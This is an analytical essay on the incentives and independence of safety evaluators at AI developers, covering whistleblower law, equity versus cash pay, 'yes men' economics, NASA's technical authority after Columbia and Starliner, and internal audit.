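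SB 53 is harder to apply to disputes over less serious incidents. If an employee thinks an event deserves the second-highest grade and a manager insists on the third, there may be no catastrophic danger and no broken rule. Boeing's unit members had broader protection, since the FAA treated pressure over a cabin light as a violation. An AI developer's staff could record many slightly lenient grades without any single dispute that SB 53 covers.

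SB 53 also protects employees' disclosures only if they are made to the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, so it would not by itself protect the kind of sharing for which OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers. It might help the researchers if they had also made a protected disclosure and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

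Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least quarterly, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This lets a worried employee bypass their own manager. Anonymity may offer little protection, though, when only four or five people saw an incident, and many Boeing employees doubted that their company's reporting portal was anonymous.

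If a retaliation dispute reaches court, the employee must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because an employer can almost always name another reason for denying someone a promotion. The FAA dropped its retaliation penalty against Boeing after reexamining the evidence. An employee in California would still need enough evidence for the first step, which may be difficult if the punishment is only a duller assignment.

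New York's final RAISE Act leaves out the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Staff will work under a stricter reporting deadline, but the act gives them no matching protection if they believe their employer has missed it.

It is too early to tell whether the Californian protections work. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. Even then, the totals could be low because staff and managers rarely disagree about incidents, or because those who disagree prefer not to put it in writing.

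## Paying safety evaluators in cash instead of equity

Whistleblower laws protect employees against retaliation, but not against losing money when an honest warning makes their company less valuable. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed that AI developers pay the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release in cash instead of equity. He gave company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses) as the most obvious examples. Developers pay nearly all their staff, including these people, substantially in equity, he pointed out, and that equity would probably fall in value if the company stopped releasing models. The people whose job is to warn of danger could therefore lose huge sums by doing it.

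### What evaluators earn in 2026

Job advertisements give some idea of how developers pay evaluators. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) describes a job designing tests for catastrophic risks, advising on thresholds and writing reports that leaders can trust during "high-stakes launches". OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* covers incidents as well as evaluations, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* is for a team that tests what autonomous systems can do. Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity* reports the pay offered to the head of preparedness.

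| Job | Advertised salary | Other pay mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness researcher, OpenAI | $310,000 to $460,000 | "Generous equity", and bonuses for eligible staff |
| Agent safety researcher, OpenAI | $380,000 to $500,000 | Equity |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | $555,000 | Equity |
| Frontier red team engineer, Anthropic | $320,000 to $850,000 | Matching of equity that staff donate |

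None of the advertisements gives the size of the equity grant, but the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give a rough indication. In 2025 the subsidiary recorded £87 million in pay and £168 million in share-based compensation for its 110 employees, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. Equity was therefore about two-thirds of the total. These figures cover all staff, not just evaluators, and the share-based amount is an accounting cost, not money employees received.

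Anthropic's equity recently became much easier to sell. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, but this is a poor guide to what a typical evaluator holds, because early employees got far more shares for far less money. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites one outside estimate that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million in vested equity (equity that is already theirs). The company's filing does not show how the wealth is distributed.

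Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, vest over four years of service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that they also had a second condition, tied to the listing. Until November, an evaluator who held these units therefore needed the listing to go ahead. A finding that threatened to stop it would have put the whole grant at risk, not just a few per cent of its value. Nobody has shown that an evaluator reasoned this way.

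IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that employees had an earlier chance to sell in April, when Anthropic arranged a sale of about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each. They could sell another 10% of their holdings on the day of the listing and can sell a further 35% after the company's annual results in early 2027. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The rule stops an evaluator from selling quickly on news of a bad test result, so she still owns the shares when the result becomes public.

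OpenAI has not gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying work on AI safety had to advance first. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks the company will be ready in 2027 (Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*). Until it goes public, staff can in practice sell their shares only through sales to investors like the one in October 2025, when current and former employees reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares.

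### How much a warning could cost an evaluator

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator holds $2.4 million in unvested equity. If her company delays a launch, its share price will fall by 5%, costing her $120,000. If ruling against the launch has a 50% chance of delaying it, her expected cost is $60,000.

But a missed hazard can also reduce the value of her equity. Suppose launching now carries a 15% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, and a delay would prevent it. The launch then has an expected cost to her of 15% of $1.2 million, or $180,000. This is more than the $120,000 she would lose from a delay, so her equity gives her a reason to be cautious. If the chance of an accident is only 1%, the expected cost falls to $12,000, and she has a financial reason to favour launching.

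More generally, let *p* be the chance of an accident that a delay would prevent, and *L* the share of the company's value that the accident would destroy. Equity gives evaluators a financial reason to support the delay when *p* × *L* is greater than 5%.

| Fall in share price after an accident | Chance of an accident above which equity favours caution |
|---|---|
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 6.25% |
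| 100% | 5% |

The size of her holding does not change these break-even points, because it multiplies the cost of a delay and the loss a delay would prevent equally. Her 50% influence over the decision does not change them either, because a ruling that fails to cause a delay costs her nothing and prevents nothing. A larger holding strengthens whichever incentive she already has.

Even if an accident would wipe out the company, its probability would have to be above 5% before her equity gave her a financial reason to favour caution. Capability thresholds mostly concern dangers that are less likely than that but would hurt many people outside the company, and the share price doesn't reflect most of those people's losses. Equity therefore gives evaluators a stronger incentive to prevent an embarrassing product failure next month than to guard against a small chance of a catastrophe.

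The date of sale matters too. If she expects to have sold half her shares before an accident happens, while a delay would hit all of them now, each break-even point doubles. *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) reports an experiment that supports the importance of timing. Participants played members of an audit committee, which oversees a company's financial reports. Those whose pay followed the interests of current shareholders preferred reports that were too favourable, while those whose pay followed the interests of future shareholders preferred reports that were too gloomy. Participants without stock-based pay were the most objective. The experiment did not involve safety judgments, but it supports Scholl's view that cash is better than a cleverly designed grant of shares.

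The 5% is the least certain number in the example. Investors might ignore a short delay, or even welcome it as a sign of competence, in which case the conflict would largely disappear. Anthropic has not been listed long enough to provide much evidence.

### Objections to cash pay

One supporter of paying evaluators in cash thought the strongest objection was that a warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose money by giving it. If an evaluator with $2.4 million in shares calls for a delay, her colleagues know she isn't doing it for the money. Scholl replied that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should respond with actions it has fixed beforehand. If the response depends on what the evaluator sacrificed, he argued, the company's process is broken. His critic agreed but did not expect AI companies to have a working process, and still concluded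 that they should pay evaluators in cash.

Equity makes an evaluator's warning more convincing but makes a reassuring ruling less convincing, because the evaluator stands to gain when the ruling is reassuring. Many rulings are reassuring, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe those too.

A related objection is that colleagues may trust evaluators more if everyone has the same stake. An evaluator with equity can say that a delay will hurt her as much as them, while one on a special contract may seem to belong to a rival group. This is plausible, and the Boeing panel heard that formal independence had made some engineers hesitate to discuss problems with each other. But Moore and colleagues' experiments on affiliation suggest that the loyalty that makes colleagues listen to an evaluator can also bias her. A company can also include people without giving them a financial interest.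 Anthropic is issuing its employees a class of shares that carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Replacing equity with cash is expensive, but a company of Anthropic's size could afford to do it for its evaluators. During the 2024 debate, one participant estimated that replacing equity with cash for a thousand engineers and researchers would cost about $600 million a year. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of them work on evaluations. Replacing $2.4 million of equity that vests over four years costs $600,000 a year per person, or $30 million a year for 50 evaluators. Anthropic's stock-based compensation expense was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

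The harder problem is deciding how much cash to pay in place of shares. Anthropic's shares were worth $25.91 in the April sale and $83 at the listing. An evaluator who had accepted $600,000 in cash instead of shares in April would have given up shares worth about $1.9 million by November. She would also have avoided the risk of a fall in the share price, but people who expect their company to succeed will not see that as a fair trade. Some of them would choose jobs building models instead, and the company could lose good evaluators.

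The role of safety evaluator is also hard to define. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* describes engineers who build automated tests of whether models are safe to release, and they are clearly evaluators. OpenAI's agent safety researchers both train models and measure them. The on-call staff who dismissed the alert before the Hugging Face attack also made a safety judgment, though few people would call them evaluators. A narrow definition leaves such people out, while a wide one costs more and makes it awkward for staff to move between teams. One participant in the debate would have preferred no technical or policy staff to hold equity whose value depends on profits.

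Paying leaders in equity creates the same problem on a larger scale, because they make the final decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about $13.3 million in stock units and options in 2025, compared with a salary of about $654,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic paid only its testers in cash, their reports might become more objective, but they would still go to someone with a large financial stake in the launch.

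Cash pay also doesn't stop managers who want a launch to go ahead from giving an evaluator a poor rating, a dull assignment or no promotion. The salary itself may depend on how the business performs. OpenAI reserves the right to change its preparedness researchers' base pay and other compensation according to "team or company results".

Anthropic already pays one group the way Scholl suggests. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, receive $400,000 a year in cash. They may not hold Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Trustees do not run safety tests, and there is no public evidence on how the arrangement affects their judgment. The arrangement does show that Anthropic can write such terms for people with power over the company, and that it valued their having no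 financial stake in its success.

### The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's equity

Scholl raised the question again when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith had written that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company and with its equity losing value. Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought people in such jobs should, as a basic precaution, make sure they would not lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

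Carlsmith acknowledged that equity could bias a safety evaluation, and that it could also make someone with an accurate view of the risk prefer what was good for shareholders. Refusing the equity would do much to solve this, though a salary can create a similar bias if people fear losing it. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate money, and he also valued his own freedom and security and helping his family. He planned to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

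He also distinguished three arrangements that are easy to confuse. A company could stop giving equity to anyone, or it could pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay equal to their colleagues'. If it did neither, safety staff could face pressure to give up their equity voluntarily and take a large pay cut, which would make safety jobs less attractive to researchers who care about both safety and money.

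Another Anthropic employee doubted that equity affected their decisions much. They had argued internally for commercially costly measures without, as far as they could recall, ever thinking about their shares. They believed friends, colleagues and a high-status job biased them far more. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so failing to notice an effect is weak evidence against it. Research on motivated reasoning supports the critic, but also the employee's suspicion that affiliation is a strong source of bias. If so, cash pay would remove less of the bias than Scholl hoped.

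The same employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, and said that the company matched such gifts three to one for relatively early employees and one to one for later ones, up to a limit. A pledge removes the motive of personal gain, but donors still want their shares to be worth more. Matching can also increase the amount of money that depends on the share price. If an evaluator pledges $1.2 million in shares and the company adds three times as many, a 5% fall in the price costs the charities $240,000. The employee accepted that pledged money is still a source of bias, but argued that colleagues with similar charitable aims held so much equity that one person giving up theirs would hardly change the incentive.

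### Rewards for work that a company can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why strong financial rewards can make people do a worse job. It considers an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect skills that the test does not cover.

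In the simplest version, the employee does two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a fixed salary plus *b* dollars for each unit of measured output. Holmström and Milgrom show that the best value of *b* is

*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. In the denominator, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measurement. The more luck there is, the weaker the reward should be, because the employee bears the risk.

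If the two tasks compete for time and attention, *C*₁₂ is positive, and rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. Suppose an extra hour of countable work is worth $100 to the company, an extra hour of careful checking is worth $200, and *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂. The numerator is then 100 − 200 × ½, or zero, and the company should pay a fixed salary with no bonus. If careful checking is worth more than $200 an hour, even a small bonus for countable work does harm.

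For an AI evaluator, the countable work might be the number of tests finished before the launch date. The work that is harder to count includes reading transcripts of odd runs, trying one more way to elicit a dangerous ability, and making sure that old tests still work. A manager can easily see that a test finished late, but not that an evaluator stopped looking an hour too early. The model assumes that people do some of this less visible work without a bonus, because they find it interesting or feel responsible for it. A fixed salary relies on that motive, so it works best for a company that hires conscientious evaluators.

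Equity does little to make an evaluator more diligent on an ordinary day. A $2.4 million holding is less than two millionths of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and the share price depends on thousands of other people, so for her, changes in the price are nearly all luck. But a ruling that stops a major launch could move the price by itself, which makes the incentive strongest when she is about to rule on an important model.

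### Deferral, clawback and pay for accuracy

A company that wants to keep some performance pay can defer part of an award for several years, so that the employee bears some of the cost of problems that appear later. Banks have used deferral widely since the financial crisis. International standards issued in 2009 called for them to defer 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. Deferral suits risks that show up within the deferral period, but it does less for rare disasters. Delaying pay can also weaken penalties, as even a three-month wait did for the loan officers in India.

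Deferred shares, unlike deferred cash, keep an evaluator's wealth tied to the company for longer, which strengthens the conflict of interest that Scholl wants to remove. Both can make it expensive to resign in protest if employees who leave lose what has not yet vested.

A clawback lets the company take back pay it has already awarded, as Boeing's board can do when an executive compromises safety. For an evaluator, it could apply to deliberate falsification. Applying it to every missed hazard would be risky, because honest evaluators miss things, and a frightened one might call every model dangerous or avoid recording doubts. Evidence from company accounts suggests that people adapt to clawbacks. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that adopted them voluntarily. Managers inflated profits less through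 accounting adjustments but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending, and total manipulation did not fall. Similarly, an evaluator who can lose pay for altering scores might choose easier tests instead.

Auditors in Gujarat were paid for accuracy. The multitask model suggests that paying AI evaluators this way could discourage them from looking for dangers that no test covers, because a back-check can't easily measure whether they looked. If only repeatable scores earn a bonus, evaluators have a reason to focus on those scores. A small bonus, or random back-checks without any bonus, would distort their effort less.

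During the debate over Scholl's proposal, someone suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then awarding a huge prize. Others objected that this would exclude anyone who needs an income, and that unpaid evaluators would probably find other rewards, some contrary to the purpose of the job. Also, if a correct warning leads to a delay, events may never prove it right.

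### Pay rules for bank control staff

Banking regulators have set rules on how banks pay their risk and control staff. The Financial Stability Forum, now the Financial Stability Board, said in its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) that banks should pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and enough to reflect the importance of their role. The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 made this law. It ties control staff's pay to the objectives of their own function and requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The European Banking Authority adds that control staff's pay should be mostly fixed.

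European law requires banks to pay at least half of senior staff's larger bonuses in shares or similar instruments, and these staff can include the heads of control functions. The bank rules keep a risk officer's pay from depending on the results of one trading desk or branch network, but it can still depend on the results of the whole bank. One desk's profits may hardly affect a large bank's share price, but the models under test are most of an AI developer's business, so the pay of an evaluator with company shares still depends on the success of the models she checks. A developer that copied the wording of the bank rules would need to add a limit on equity to get the same protection.

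There is little direct evidence that these pay rules improve judgment, because regulators introduced them alongside many other reforms. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), the best-known related study, scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses and did better during the crisis. This supports paying control staff well, but the score also included the risk officer's rank and the quality of board oversight, and cautious banks may have chosen to do all these things. The study did not test whether the risk officer's pay was independent of the business.

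### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity can also give a company power over former employees. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had researched AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing and expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

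Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He called the provision an embarrassing mistake and said he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Other terms allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged. Because the company was private, anyone excluded might have no practical way to sell their equity.

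Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

Nobody has shown that these agreements changed an evaluation result. They applied when people left, and would most clearly have kept former staff from describing how OpenAI made decisions. But an evaluator who knew the terms would have had a reason to avoid a dispute that might end in her resignation. A company would find it much harder to threaten salary it has already paid, or shares that an employee can freely sell on a stock exchange. Anthropic's staff have such shares, which gives them some protection that OpenAI's staff still lack.

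## Moving safety measurement out of product teams

Even an evaluator who owns no shares has a manager who rates her work and influences her next job. If that manager is also responsible for the launch, her alarming results make his job harder. A company could instead put its evaluators in a separate department, under someone who has no launch to deliver. Similar separations in other industries have had mixed results. Boeing only partly separated the employees who did certification work on behalf of the FAA. Wells Fargo's auditors reported to the board and still missed the misconduct. Wall Street research became less biased after a settlement that changed pay and budgets as well as reporting lines.

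### Why subordinates agree with their managers

A manager can get a biased answer without wanting one. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor rates their work by personal judgment.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains how the model works. A manager needs to estimate something uncertain, and an employee can investigate it for him. The harder she works, the more accurate her estimate, but he cannot see her effort. If the truth never comes out, he can only compare her estimate with his own, rougher one and reward her when the two are close. This gives her some reason to work, because two estimates of the same thing tend to be close when both are near the truth, but she can also match his estimate by finding out what he thinks.

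Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold at 40%, and expects her manager to think 10%. If she gives her own view a weight of 0.6 and his a weight of 0.4, she reports

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

If the company sends every estimate of 30% or more to a senior committee, the committee won't see this one. With these invented weights, she would have to believe the chance was about 43% before she reported 30%, so the company's unchanged rule is in effect much weaker.

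Her manager cannot easily correct for this. A report of 28% could also come from an evaluator who believes 20% and expects him to think 40%. To recover her real estimate, he would have to know what she thought his opinion was.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary is also sometimes better, but the reason is that bonuses draw effort away from work that is hard to measure.

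Other economists have questioned how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the right contract can make an employee both work hard and report truthfully. They prove this in a model, and a company might struggle to write such a contract for judgments about rare disasters. Nyman and Cummins studied employees who compete for a prize, such as a promotion, and found that competition itself can turn them into yes men. Paying each person under an individual contract reduces the problem. A developer that ranks its evaluators against one another might therefore make them more cautious about disagreeing.

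Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. Managers who wanted independent estimates would hide their own opinions until the employee had reported, yet managers surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests they do this because their own bosses would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with him. It offers no data, but if the explanation is right, changing one manager would not solve the problem, because the pressure to agree comes from higher up.

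In the model, moving evaluators elsewhere is also not enough to get their real estimates. Suppose the evaluator now works for a head of risk whose estimate she expects to be 60%. With the same weights, she reports 48%, which is higher than her own estimate because she is still shading her report towards her boss's view. The company would also have to stop rewarding agreement. One easy first step is to have evaluators record their estimates before anyone senior gives an opinion.

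### Technical, managerial and financial independence

In software engineering, verification and validation means checking that a product meets its requirements and its users' needs. *Definition of IV&V* defines this work as independent if the organisation doing it is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developers. The current edition of the engineering standard IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025) sets requirements for these checks that vary with how much is at stake.

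Technical independence means that the people checking a system did not build it and that they form their own understanding of it, with their own tools if possible. Two teams that share a faulty scoring program will make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. METR is an outside organisation, but it lacked full managerial independence when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post.

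Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for the checks, so the developers cannot end an awkward inquiry by cutting its funding. The pollution auditors in Gujarat normally lacked this independence because the factories they audited paid them.

This last test covers the team's budget but not its members' personal wealth. A safety department could control its own budget while everyone in it held millions of dollars in company shares. Separating the department from product teams and paying its staff in cash therefore address different conflicts of interest, and a company that did only one would leave the other conflict unresolved.

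The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, call independence the most misunderstood feature of such checks. They recommend wider checks when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences and deadlines are critical, but warn that those deadlines, along with tight budgets, can push managers to cut the checks instead. An AI developer is in this position shortly before a major launch.

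### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

NASA tried to build all of this into one organisation after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in February 2003. A piece of foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also examined how NASA made decisions. Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis* lists pressure to keep to the launch schedule among the factors that contributed to the accident. The board had expected to find NASA's safety staff deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management but found that they were not, according to its report *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its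 own margins."

In its *Recommendations*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a new, independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers (permission to fly without meeting a standard). The authority would also run the system for reporting hazards and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

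The authority would also "decide what is and is not an anomalous event". The board had seen the people running a programme choose misleading categories. It told NASA to return to the industry's standard definition of foreign object debris, meaning loose material that could damage a spacecraft, and to drop "statistically deceptive" alternatives such as "processing debris".

These powers go well beyond those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Under the board's design, a shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a part that did not meet the standard would have needed the authority's consent.

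Without changing a reporting line, the board also addressed this pressure by telling NASA to keep enough spare panels for the shuttle's wings, so that engineers could decide on repairs without worrying about schedules and costs. With a spare available, an engineer could reject a panel without having to delay a flight. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o worked in a similar way.

### What reviewers found at NASA

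NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority in response. SpaceRef reported that a task group assessing NASA's preparations for returning to flight felt the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. The group was judging whether the new structure was in place, before that structure had much of a record.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme to predict how the structure would perform over time. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the simulation, which had nine connected parts, including launch rates, safety staffing, learning from incidents and the authority itself. The researchers ran it 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

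In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness still declined slowly, because years of success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources to more urgent work. In the remaining runs, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. The authority lost credibility because it lacked staff, money or support. Accidents became frequent, and its overwhelmed staff granted many waivers so that flights could continue.

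The 75% depends on which assumptions the researchers varied and by how much, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. NASA's technical authority programme also helped to fund the work. The simulation is more useful for showing how an independent unit might fail. An authority with the same formal powers succeeded in some runs and collapsed in others, depending on factors such as its staffing and resources.

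Dulac and colleagues also found a gap in the design. The senior engineers who held the authority's power had their own budgets and chain of management, but they relied on "trusted agents" who worked for both the authority and the shuttle project. These agents still faced the project's deadlines, and other employees outside the authority did much of the safety analysis. An AI developer could create the same gap by making its head of safety completely independent while leaving engineers on the product team to run the tests and summarise the results.

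In the researchers' simulation, the number of waivers was a poor early warning of trouble because it rose sharply only once risk was already climbing. A growing backlog of incidents under investigation gave earlier warning. The researchers also suggested tracking whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which assignments carry prestige. A developer could track this by recording who applies to join its evaluation teams and who asks to leave.

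### The Starliner test flight

NASA still had technical authorities two decades later, when it sent two astronauts to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station in June 2024, and it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. The astronauts had planned to stay for about a week, but NASA sent the capsule back without them, and they returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

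NASA published an investigation in February 2026. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency had let its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. The Columbia board had wanted to keep this kind of pressure away from technical judgments. The published summaries do not include the technical authorities' advice, so the authorities may have given way, or given good advice that others ignored. NASA finally chose the cautious option after reviewing flight data and running ground tests, even though this embarrassed Boeing and undermined NASA's plans for a second provider.

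NASA did not declare a mishap during the Starliner flight. If it had declared one soon after the docking, its safety office would have become responsible for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charles Precourt, a member of the agency's safety panel, said that without a declaration it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. Many employees believed their only objective was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

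NASA declared a "Type A" mishap, its most serious class, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The panel has since recommended that NASA require timely declarations, according to NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report. An independent safety office has little influence over an event if the programme it is supposed to check decides whether to involve the office. At an AI developer, the on-call staff who sort alerts similarly decide whether to involve the safety department.

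NASA had bought Starliner under a contract that kept its engineers at a distance from Boeing's work. Aerospace America reports that this left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. Isaacman added that investigations of faults on earlier Starliner flights had often stopped before reaching the direct cause. As in aircraft certification, the engineers who knew the most about the vehicle worked for the company that stood to gain the most from its approval.

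Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and sustained commitment from leaders. A reporting line directly provides only the first. The panel worried about the others too, because NASA was losing staff, changing leaders and facing uncertain budgets.

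### Where evaluators sit at AI developers

AI developers have published much more about who makes decisions about a model than about who manages the people testing it. OpenAI says its research leads for catastrophic risks report to the head of safety. If so, they have some managerial independence from the product teams, although the chief executive can overrule them.

At Anthropic, one team reported on the research abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, and a second team criticised the report. This gave some technical independence, because the second team was judging work it had not done. But both teams' findings went to a chief executive with a large equity stake.

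Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* nor the system card for Opus 4.6 explains who rates the evaluators, who decides on their promotion, or whether a product manager has a say in either. These details matter most for the yes-men problem, because an evaluator can report to the head of safety while a product manager's comments still influence her annual review. Boeing's unit members similarly still depended on company supervisors after their unit had moved.

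Google DeepMind and Meta have published less about their evaluators. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had internal councils approve plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, left the final classification of a model's risk to senior decision-makers. Both documents show where leaders can overrule evaluators, but neither explains how the company rates or promotes evaluators.

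### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines of defence that banks use. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he argues that the design could help a developer find risks that no team is responsible for, manage other risks better, and give directors a better view of what managers are doing.

Schuett argues separately for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors would assess whether the company's risk management works, report directly to the board and stay independent of senior management. They could also receive concerns from whistleblowers.

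Such auditors could check whether staff wrote down a pass mark before seeing the score, why they discarded certain runs, and whether anyone changed a report after a manager read the draft. They could also sample the alerts that on-call staff had dismissed and ask why. They would not have to repeat the evaluations or decide how dangerous a model is. An auditor could have noticed the one-sided follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey.

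Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. AI developers may have more trouble than banks finding such auditors, because few people know enough about evaluations to audit them, and most of those who do already work for developers or hope to.

The European AI Office's code of practice also asks developers that sign it to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks. It asks them to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another independent body that the company's processes are adequate. Developers are also asked to promote a healthy risk culture, including incentives and enough independence for risk staff to make unbiased assessments.

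That language covers both pay and reporting lines, which few other rules for AI developers do. But it leaves the design to the company, so it is unclear whether a safety team with its own head would satisfy the code if that head holds equity and reports to an executive who wants the launch to go ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

### Evaluators from outside the company

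An outside organisation is more independent of a developer's managers than any internal department, because those managers cannot promote or demote its staff. Its overall independence still depends on the terms on which the developer gives it access.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors are closer to the evidence than most outsiders have been. But the limits on Apollo Research's conversations with staff restrict whom it can question, and an employee with doubts about a result may not want to share them in front of the company. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a job Schuett proposes for internal auditors.

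The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 provides for outside review of some of its risk reports by experts without major conflicts of interest. METR's criticism of the staff survey shows that such a review can find real faults, and that Anthropic will sometimes let the public read about them. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and a reviewer who expects a veto might soften a criticism without outsiders knowing.

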